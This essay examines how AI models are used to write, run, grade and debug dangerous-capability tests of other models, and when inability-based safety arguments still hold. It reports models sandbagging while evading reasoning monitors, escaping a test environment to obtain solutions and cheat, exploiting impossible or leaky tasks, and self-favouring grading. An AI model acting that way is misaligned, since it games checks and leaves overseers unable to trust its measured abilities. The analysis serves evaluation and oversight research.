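# Using AI models to design and grade tests of other AI models' dangerous capabilities

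## Inability arguments and the jobs models do in them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. Developers of the most advanced systems concentrate on three abilities: breaking into computer systems, helping to make chemical or biological weapons, and doing AI research well enough to speed up the development of stronger models. They run the tests before release. If a model scores poorly, they can argue that it is safe because it could not cause the harm even if somebody wanted it to. AI models now do a growing share of the testing work, including writing questions, coaching the model under test, marking its answers and repairing the software that runs the tests. Whether a poor score still supports the safety argument when models have done this work depends on what the argument requires.

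### Capabilities, thresholds and ruling out

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts an ability as dangerous only when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. How closely a test can match the real harm therefore varies by field. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a test can come close to a real attack. Biology tests are further removed from the harm. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multistage work.

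A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two. At the High level, a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and at the Critical level, it could open unprecedented new ones. For AI research, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High means an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher the help of a strong mid-career research engineer. Company policies like this one have also become a basis for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

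Ruling out a threshold means concluding, firmly enough to act on, that a model falls short of it. The burden of proof lies on the claim that the capability is absent, as OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in August 2026 shows. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the defenders) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, though it did not claim that Astra met either condition. That uncertainty alone led the company to tighten security and pause internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls.

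Other developers have had the same difficulty. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The blogger Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's assessment of that model could not rule out various thresholds either. When developers do rule out a threshold, they tend to rely on the model's failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, partly because it showed several of the same weaknesses that Anthropic had counted as disqualifying in an earlier model.

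### The argument in six premises

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. The paper's sketch for a current system sets a very strict threshold, treating risk as unacceptable once the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand or more people reaches one in ten million.

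The inability argument is one way to meet such a bar. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains it with an analogy in which an unguarded diamond is safe from a robber who is still an infant. The paper's standard form of the argument has six premises. In the wording below, the subject is the model under test.

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has identified the strategies by which users or the subject itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained the subject.
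2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for those strategies, such that a model unable to do the tasks is unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The subject fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning (further training) aimed at them.
4. The fine-tuning reliably draws out whatever ability the subject has.
5. The subject will go on failing for as long as the deployment lasts, even as it learns or as people modify it.
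6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with malicious users and with the AI system.

Much of the argument depends on premise 2. A proxy task has to be a necessary step toward the harm, or at least no harder than one. If it demands more than a real attacker would need, a model can fail it and still be dangerous. To assess the threat of a model surviving and copying itself across the internet, Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether it can use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework, without help. Success would remove one reason to think the model could not carry out the threat, but would not prove that it could.

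A separate worry is that an evaluation may be incomplete. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) breaks an evaluation into four steps. The evaluators map how the dangerous ability depends on lesser ones, write tasks that measure each lesser ability, run the tasks to estimate the probability that the model can solve each one, and combine the estimates into a single probability for the dangerous ability. If the map omits something, the scores will not reveal the gap, and Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for showing that a map is complete.

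Premise 4 is about elicitation, the effort to draw out the subject's best performance. Clymer and colleagues regarded supervised fine-tuning, in which the subject trains on human demonstrations of the task, as the best method available in 2024, but they listed four ways it could miss an ability. The subject might solve the task by a route the demonstrations do not contain, or the training process might fail for technical reasons. The demonstrations might be too few or too similar, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Evaluators can also leave out basic techniques. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked techniques such as best-of-N (letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt) and chain-of-thought prompting (having it reason in writing before it answers), though the company thought it unlikely that it had badly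 underestimated its models.

The last two premises extend to use outside the laboratory. After release, people can wrap a model in prompts, tools and control code, known as a scaffold, that no red team tried. To leave a margin of safety, Clymer and colleagues therefore want the hardest version of a task that the subject can manage to be much easier than the dangerous one. They rated the argument strong at its best but weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. OpenAI's finding about Astra suggests that the argument is already close to failing for cybersecurity. It is further from failing in areas such as novel biological weapons.

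### Two kinds of wrong result

A false positive credits the subject with an ability it lacks, while a false negative misses or understates an ability it has. For an inability argument, the false negative is the more dangerous error because it leads a developer to release a model without the extra safeguards it needs. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with "very high risk" cyber abilities that evaluators class as "medium risk" because it underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A false positive is less harmful, mostly causing delay and needless restrictions on legitimate users.

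A false pass is also easier to catch than a false failure. A sceptic can check a pass by rerunning what the tested model produced, such as a working exploit. A failure leaves only a record of unsuccessful attempts. The model may lack the ability, but the record is equally consistent with a bad prompt, a broken test machine or a grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an output succeeds) that missed a correct answer.

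Some invented figures illustrate how a pass can be stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose the subject can do the task, but four things must go right for the result to show it: the task is sound, the elicitation works, the software runs, and the grader recognises success. If each goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four go right 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, and the test misses a real ability about one time in three. Suppose a subject without the ability passes by mistake 1% of the time. Someone who began at even odds should, after a pass, put the probability that the subject has the ability at 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.01), or more than 98%. After a failure, the probability is 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.99), which is still about 26%. Repeating the test helps less than one might hope, because a fault in the task or the software will usually still be there.

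### One test, four jobs

Models can take over four jobs in an evaluation: writing the tasks and their answer keys; eliciting the tested model's best work; grading its output; and building and debugging the test software and interpreting the results. A test of whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw involves all four. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark (CVE is a public catalogue of known software flaws). The percentage doesn't show how many of the roughly 190 misses were beyond the model and how many resulted from a poor prompt, a faulty setup or a grading mistake.

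One item in a test like this might use a small program that displays image files. One of the program's functions accepts the width given in a file's header without checking it, so a file with a false width makes the program write past the end of the memory set aside for the picture. The subject gets the source code and a running copy of the program on an isolated machine, and it succeeds if it builds an image file that makes the program reveal a secret string.

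Writing this item involves picking the flaw, stripping telltale comments from the code, hiding the string, and preparing an answer key, which here is a working exploit. This work supports premise 2, that the tasks stand in for the harmful strategies. Suppose a model writes the item and mistakenly picks a version of the program in which the maintainers had already fixed the flawed function. If the model never runs its own exploit, nobody notices the mistake. Every subject fails, however skilled, and the result looks like inability. Such faults do occur. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI's models received accidentally impossible tasks in training and used shared infrastructure to cheat on them.

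The elicitor (the person, model or program that tries to draw out the subject's best performance) then writes the prompt and builds the scaffold, which might include a debugger and a file for notes. It also decides how many commands the subject may issue and how many attempts it gets. Premise 4, that elicitation was good enough, depends on this work, which also bears on premise 6, since outsiders will build their own scaffolds. The number of attempts alone can decide the result. If the subject's exploit works one time in twenty, a single attempt will fail 95% of the time. Twenty independent attempts have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of at least one success, and a hundred will almost always produce one. An attacker with a budget can pay for a hundred attempts. An elicitor that stops after one or two will usually report a false negative, and the log will show no mistake.

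Grading supports premise 3, that the subject fails. Grading this item is nearly trivial, because a few lines of code can compare the subject's string with the hidden one. It becomes harder when evaluators want to measure a margin of safety. They may then give partial credit for an attack that found the flaw but never extracted the string, or ask for a written report on the flaw. Comparing strings can't determine whether a report is right, so a model grader has to judge. It can reject a correct account of an unfamiliar flaw (a false negative) or accept a fluent account of a flaw that does not exist (a false positive). Grading written biology protocols always involves this problem, because testing whether a protocol works requires a laboratory.

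The remaining job is to build the software around the item, including the isolated machine, its connection to the subject, time limits and logs, and then to read the results. The software also supports premise 3, by making sure that a failure belongs to the subject. If the image program crashes on start-up, no attack can succeed, and the resulting zeros look the same as those of a subject that lacks the ability until someone reads the log. Reading the results bears on premise 4 too, because transcripts can show that the subject refused, ran out of time or gave up early. They can also show that a score is too high. In the evaluation behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and obtained solutions that helped them cheat. Scores earned that way would be false positives for the tasks themselves, although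 the theft fairly demonstrated the ability that the tasks were meant to measure.

Models sometimes express suspicion that they are being evaluated. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. When a transcript shows both this suspicion and a weak performance, the person or model reading it has to decide whether the subject was doing its best.

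## Which parts of dangerous-capability testing developers have given to models

Models now do much of the grading and transcript reading in dangerous-capability testing, but scientists still write most of the biology tests, and people still make the final decision on a model's risk. The best evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. Two long ones, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards), appeared in the first days of September 2026.

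### Writing the tests

Developers first decide which harms to test for. To do this for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own specialists. It called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain.

Specialists also write many of the questions. To build TroubleshootingBench, a test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out protocols they had used, add realistic mistakes, and describe the failed experiments that would result. Independent experts reviewed the resulting 156 questions, and twelve experts took the test to set a human baseline. Astra scored 48.4%, compared with 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile.

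OpenAI grades its tests for the Critical level in biology against laboratory measurements, and no model judges the answers. In one test, the model being tested sees how about half of 411 mutations affected a human protein and predicts the effects of the rest. A formula then compares the predictions with unpublished results from Velocity Bio, a company that runs such experiments. Astra scored 0.40 out of a possible 1, below the threshold of 0.60. It also fell short on the other three tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was below Critical in biology. The thresholds depend on human judgment. OpenAI found them hard to set, and for the three newest tests it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

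OpenAI has dropped an older test whose answer key came from a model. The model being tested had to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly, and BPNet, a family of specialised neural networks, predicted how well each design would work. Nobody measured the binding in a laboratory. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a model like Astra was getting better at biology or only learning to imitate BPNet's mistakes.

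### Drawing out the subject's best work

OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds on Astra and describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. In its most demanding cyber tests, it kept human help to a minimum. Experts gave Astra a goal, a browser's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself to delegate to, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The experts then found that the browser version lacked some of the protections ordinary users have, which might have exaggerated the result. They asked for an attack on the official release, which took 12 more hours.

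Refusals can make a model look less able than it is, so OpenAI counts them as correct answers when it calculates an upper bound. On a 60-question test of know-how that specialists rarely write down, Astra scored 63.3%, below the expert threshold of 80%. Counting refusals as correct added the equivalent of 16 questions and raised its score to 90%. Whether Astra crosses the threshold therefore depends heavily on the probes OpenAI uses to detect refusals.

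Anthropic relied more on people to draw out dangerous biological knowledge. It had experts and, for the first time, its own STEM fellows try to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1. The fellows found that they needed their own subject knowledge to phrase questions so that they got useful answers. Anthropic wrote that getting the most scientific help out of a model remains error-prone even for researchers who have used such models extensively.

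In one test, Anthropic used an older model's work to coach a newer one. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given an RNA sequence design task to 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic gave the same task to Mythos 5.1, then repeated it with eight graded reports from attempts by the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the reports. But with the reports, it also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as much text to work with, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the coaching.

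### Marking the answers

A program that confirms a cyberattack worked often can't determine how the tested model carried it out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and took control using a different published flaw it recalled from memory. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws inflated the score.

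Several tests use a model as a second grader. In ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges, the model being tested must break into a target and retrieve a freshly generated string, and an AI agent must then confirm that it used the intended flaw. In PostTrainBench Lite, the tested model has five hours to improve a small language model. Another language model checks the attempt for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives zero to any attempt it classes as cheating. For SEC-Bench Pro, which covers 183 flaws in browser engines, OpenAI found that the public grading program was not good enough at tracing an attack to its cause, so it added an agent that reads the tested model's transcript and checks whether repairing the flawed code stops the attack.

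OpenAI does not name the models behind these judges or report how often security experts agree with them, so it is unclear whether the judges are weaker than Astra, equal to it or copies of it. In ExploitGym and PostTrainBench Lite, the judge can only take credit away, so the score ends up too low if the judge wrongly flags cheating and stays too high if it misses a shortcut. A wrongly lowered score did no harm in cybersecurity, because OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level anyway. But OpenAI concluded that Astra was below High for AI research, and a judge that mistook honest work for cheating would have wrongly strengthened the case for that conclusion.

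Free-text biology answers leave more room for grading error. OpenAI describes who wrote the questions for its two free-text tests and how human experts scored on them, but not who or what marked Astra's answers. Anthropic uses an automatic scorer in a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic says this scorer could reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus, and it intends to drop the test.

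Anthropic relied mainly on human graders to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could help develop novel weapons. Experts in biology and chemistry scored the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that only a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. A mean or median of the chemists' scores would hide their disagreement about whether the model is useful at all.

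### Reading transcripts and repairing the software

Anthropic used an older, weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for part of its search for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the company's description. Sonnet 4.5 read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests and scored each for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. A researcher then reviewed by hand every transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for any other concern. This review catches false alarms, but it can't catch sandbagging that Sonnet 4.5 missed. Opus 4.6 was much more capable than Sonnet 4.5 on some tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, Anthropic reported 68.8% for Opus 4.6 and 13.6% for Sonnet 4.5.

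OpenAI tested how well AI monitors detect a model that deliberately underperforms. It instructed Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. A question counted as sandbagged if Astra answered it correctly without the instruction and incorrectly with it, so the researchers knew which cases the monitors should catch. A monitor that saw only the model's written reasoning caught nearly all such cases with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even when Sol was told to avoid detection. When Astra was told the same, the monitor caught fewer than 11%. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which saw the full transcripts, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret.

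That experiment tested what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do unprompted. When the researchers told it only that its reasoning was under observation, it didn't hide its sandbagging on these questions. The 11% figure also can't be applied to Anthropic's check, which used a different reader on a different model. But the figure is a reason to put little weight on a model reader's report that finds nothing wrong until someone has tested that reader on known cases.

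Reading transcripts can also expose faults in the test itself. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, the model being tested had to find the working designs among five candidates without being told how many worked. The company's analysis of the transcripts showed that some earlier versions of the model had inferred the number from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a software setting.

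The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, received summaries of Astra's reasoning, but on long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of them were missing. The institute intends to monitor such summaries during its cyber evaluations, and gaps could undermine that monitoring. According to OpenAI, the institute also ran out of time to complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent, and it made no overall claim about how easy the model was to monitor.

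The test software can alter results too. Anthropic rewrote its version of a virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't regard the differences as meaningful, but they reversed the order of the two models. The company also had Opus 4.6 help debug the software used to test it. People still made the final decision. Specialist teams wrote up the findings, a separate team criticised them, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards applied.

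### Why human experts fall behind

A test loses its value when models score too high for it to separate strong models from stronger ones. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it described all its cyber tests as saturated. The model solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each. It scored 66% on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software, with one attempt at each task. Anthropic had seen abilities in internal testing that these benchmarks didn't capture, and it concluded that the benchmarks could no longer track progress.

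The same difficulty arose with AI research. Anthropic's next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out. The company then based its conclusion mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed the model could fully automate such a job with the scaffolds available then or soon afterwards. Some thought it might already be close with sufficiently powerful tools, and an experimental scaffold had more than doubled its score on one task.

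The survey is weak evidence for ruling out a dangerous ability. Even if the 16 were a random sample of staff, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them disagreed when 17% of all staff did (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). The 16 also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. But people who use a model for research every day may notice weaknesses that short tasks don't reveal, and Anthropic has come to rely more on this kind of evidence. It did not run its older AI research tasks on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. The biggest factor in its decision was that, in extensive daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

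OpenAI has also retired saturated tests, including the two it used for the High level in cybersecurity. Replacing them takes time and money. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection to the model, with usage limits that ruled out large evaluations. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, blamed these conditions on the fact that developers grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

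Harder tests can be expensive to write. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that his firm had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark using serious unpublished flaws. To do so responsibly, he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the 21 previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench would cost about $1 million to $2 million. One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would save money but limit the test to flaws the model could find.

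### A weaker Claude marks a stronger one

An online index to the April 7, 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists the ways Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, to help grade the new one. Opus 4.6 graded Mythos Preview's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and reviewed the transcripts. It was also one of the judges that scored Mythos Preview's proofs for the USAMO, the American mathematics olympiad for school students.

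On the olympiad problems, the judge was much weaker than the model it was marking. Opus 4.6 had scored 42.3% on them, against 97.6% for Mythos Preview, so more than half the available marks went to Mythos Preview for work that had earned Opus 4.6 nothing. A judge can check a proof without being able to write it, and a panel reduces the effect of any one judge's mistakes, but the index has no figures for how the panel's marks compared with those of human mathematicians. Humanity's Last Exam is easier to mark because its questions have known answers, and the grader only has to recognise a matching answer. Both tests measure general rather than dangerous ability, so Anthropic's safety decision did not rest on them directly.

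### Claude rates Claude's share of the research

The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026, uses models to measure something closer to a dangerous capability. It estimates that the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" while people supervise rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. These ratings can't be checked against an answer key, since two careful people could disagree about who led a project when a researcher chose the question and a model did nearly everything else.

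Raters who habitually credited Claude for work that people led could not have produced a total below 1% in February. So if the same raters scored both months in the same way, that habit can't explain much of the rise to 26%. They could still have overlooked work that Claude did lead, which would make the company's research look less automated than it is. This matters because Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up progress. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, it found neither, and it did not see a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI.

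### The case for using models

Developers have practical reasons to accept these risks. A researcher who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,000 transcripts that Sonnet 4.5 read would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, which is longer than some outside testers now get for an entire evaluation. A model can finish overnight, costs less than a specialist, and can grade every attempt, even when the tested model gets dozens at each task. It can also apply one rubric to all of them, whereas Anthropic's three chemists disagreed about whether Mythos 5.1 was useful. A consistent grader can still be inaccurate, though, because it can repeat the same mistake across transcripts.

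Model graders also limit how many people see hazardous material. Sending a detailed answer about making a pathogen more dangerous to a group of outside markers increases the chance of a leak. The hardest answers may still need expert review. When SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra on evading DNA screening, one response was the first to earn full credit on both of the test's criteria. OpenAI reported that SecureBio's experts then reviewed the response and found possible problems with efficiency and reliability that left its practical feasibility uncertain.

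The table lists examples in which a model did part of the testing, along with the check that the developer described. For the olympiad proofs, it gives the check listed in the index.

| Job | Documented example | Check reported |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | BPNet predicted how well Astra's DNA designs would work (OpenAI) | No laboratory measurement; test retired |
| Elicitation | Mythos 5.1 received marked reports by Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Comparison with attempts without reports, on a smaller budget |
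| Grading | An agent decided whether Astra's attacks used the intended flaw (OpenAI) | A program confirmed that each attack worked; no comparison with experts |
| Grading | Opus 4.6 helped mark proofs by Mythos Preview (*Claude Opus 4.6*) | Other judges on the panel |
| Reading results | Sonnet 4.5 looked for sandbagging by Opus 4.6 (thezvi) | A researcher followed up on flagged transcripts only |
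| Reading results | Monitors looked for sandbagging by Astra (OpenAI) | Comparison with known cases |
| Test software | Opus 4.6 helped debug its own tests (Anthropic) | No specific check of the code; Anthropic acknowledged the risk |

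## What is circular about it, and what is not

When Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped debug the software used to test it, one critic accused the company of marking its own homework. People often call such arrangements circular, and the word covers three separate faults: an argument can assume its own conclusion, it can depend on an instrument that nobody has checked except by using it, or the subject can interfere with its own measurement. A test may have one of these faults without the others, and fixing one may not fix the rest.

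### Logical, epistemic and causal circularity

An argument is circular when its conclusion, perhaps in different words, is one of its premises. In capability testing, the circularity usually comes from a definition or a rule for discarding data. Suppose a model solves one dangerous task out of fifty, and the evaluators discard the success as a fluke because the model isn't capable enough to have solved the task. They then report that it solved nothing and conclude that it isn't capable enough. Evaluators make the same mistake if they define success as whatever the grader accepts, because the grader can then never be wrong. The remedy is to remove the premise that assumes the conclusion and see what the others support. In the first example, the success stays in the results unless there is an independent reason to remove it, such as a log of the model copying the answer.

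An argument is epistemically circular when it depends on an instrument and the only reasons to trust that instrument come from its own readings or those of related instruments. The models related to a given model are its copies, models trained on its output, and any other model that tends to make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure how often models from different companies share mistakes. The remedy is an anchor, meaning evidence whose correctness does not depend on any model's judgement, such as a program that runs or an answer that an expert has checked. The anchor must cover the same kind of item as the test. For example, an expert's check of a grader's chemistry marks gives little reason to trust its virology marks.

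A test is causally circular when the subject can affect its result by some means other than doing the task. This includes changing the tasks, the answer key, the scaffold, the grader or the rules for reading the scores. A correct answer that raises the score is ordinary measurement. To prevent interference, evaluators can freeze the software and the rules before the subject gets access, keep both out of its reach, and score its saved output again with a clean copy of the software. An earlier check that the test worked is not enough if the subject could have altered the test since.

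### Checking an instrument with itself

The distinction between logical and epistemic circularity comes from the philosopher William Alston, in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). In his example, someone lists many beliefs formed by looking and listening, notes that each was true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. The argument is not logically circular, because the reliability of the senses is not among its premises, but it is epistemically circular, because the only way to establish that the beliefs were true is to look and listen again. Alston held that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses really are reliable, but could not help anyone who seriously doubted them. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), he pointed out that a crystal-ball gazer could defend gazing in the same way.

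A negative result from a model grader has the same structure. The premises are that the grader rejected every answer and that it recognises correct answers, and the conclusion is that the subject failed the tasks. The weak point is how anyone knows the second premise is true. Alston's concession does little for a safety case, because the reviewers start out doubtful and need evidence that would persuade them.

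Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) turned this worry into an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. His character Roxanne trusts her car's petrol gauge without ever having tested it. The gauge happens to work, so according to the theory she knows the tank is full when the gauge reads full. She also knows what the gauge reads, so she can infer that it was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping. Roxanne has plainly learned nothing about whether her gauge is reliable, so he thought any theory on which she knows this must be wrong.

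Stewart Cohen's *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) argues that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. In Cohen's example, a son asks his father, who is about to buy a red table, whether it might be a white table under red light. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red light. Requiring people to know first that their source is reliable would block this reasoning, but it would also threaten knowledge in general, since nobody can check the senses without using them.

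Evaluators face a weaker form of that dilemma because they can compare a grader with things other than graders. They can therefore demand evidence of its reliability in advance without doubting everything else. That evidence is harder to get when experts can't judge the tested model's work.

An invented example shows why Roxanne's method provides little evidence. Suppose evaluators don't know whether a grader's sensitivity, the share of truly successful outputs that it accepts, is 95% or 60%. They ask the grader to recheck its verdicts, and it repeats the same reasoning and confirms them all. A grader with either sensitivity would do this, so the evaluators have learned nothing about which one it has. They then give it ten answers that experts know to be correct, and it accepts all ten. The chance of this is about 60% for a grader with 95% sensitivity (0.95¹⁰) and about 0.6% for one with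 60% sensitivity (0.6¹⁰), so the odds in favour of the better grader rise about a hundredfold.

### Gravitational waves and thermometers

Scientists have met a similar problem when measuring something for the first time. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins describes a dispute over gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. To decide whose detector was good, physicists needed to know whether waves strong enough to detect were reaching the Earth, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He contrasted it with building a new type of laser, where everyone could tell when one worked because its beam could vaporise concrete.

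A working cyberattack resembles the laser, because a program can confirm it. A failed attempt resembles the detector that found nothing, because evaluators can't be sure their elicitation drew out everything the subject could do unless they already know what it could do. Exact scoring doesn't solve this, because prompts or tools that nobody tried might have succeeded. The regress therefore applies to the negative results that inability arguments depend on, even when no model has done any grading.

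The physicists also tested their detectors with electrostatic pulses of known energy. Collins objected that this calibration settles a dispute only for people who accept that the artificial pulse affects the detector as a real wave would. Evaluators can similarly plant a known trait in a model and check whether their methods find it. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 describes instructing versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to behave in odd ways, which an automated auditor identified 7 times out of 10 without human help. One of the three behaviours it missed was passive sandbagging on research that could pass for ordinary weakness, which is the case that matters most for an inability argument. Anthropic had not repeated all of these exercises on its strongest models, so Collins's objection still applies to those models.

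Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian, answered Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He argued that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results even without knowing whether the waves existed. Critics had found an error in Weber's computer program, and Weber had reported matching signals in two recordings that were in fact made hours apart. Evaluators can look for similar faults, such as a crashed test machine or a missing file, which are visible in logs whatever the subject's real ability.

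Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes a more hopeful precedent. To prove that mercury expands evenly as it warms, early investigators needed to know the true temperature at each point, which required a thermometer they already trusted. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had set the scale, but disagreed in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that didn't require knowing the true temperature. An object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of a good type should agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed close together, so Regnault preferred air. His test couldn't prove that air thermometers were right, since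 they might all have been wrong in the same way, but it could rule out a bad type.

Chang called the longer process epistemic iteration. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly agreed with it, and then used the instruments to correct the feeling. This precedent supports the hope that a weaker grader might help validate a stronger one, but it does not show that any particular attempt will succeed.

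Regnault's test applies to graders almost unchanged. Evaluators can reword a grader's instructions, or show it the same answers in a different order, and see whether its marks change. A grader that contradicts itself has failed, and evaluators can see this without an answer key. But consistency is only the weaker half of the test. Thermometer makers could also compare substances that expand in physically different ways, which gave them some protection against a shared fault. It is unclear whether models from different developers vary as much, because they learn from much of the same text. Using a model, a running program and a laboratory measurement together comes closer to the variety thermometer makers had than using three models.

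### Four hard cases

There is little circularity in a model marking its own answers against an exact key, because the grader only has to recognise a match and the authority comes from whoever established the key. The remaining worry is that a model might recognise its own work and treat it differently. Anthropic tested this by telling models that they were grading their own output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself modestly where the judgement was ambiguous, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference. Favouritism would lead to false positives, but the greater threat to an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability is the model marking its own correct answers as wrong. Checking its marks against the key would expose both errors.

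When another company's model grades free-text answers without a key, the tested model has little influence over the grader unless it hides instructions or flattery in its answers, so causal circularity is slight. But the arrangement can still be completely circular in the epistemic sense. If the evaluators trust the grader because it usually agrees with their own model, they have checked one model with another, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying the models' judgements, in the hope of reducing the risks of collusion and of a single system missing something important.

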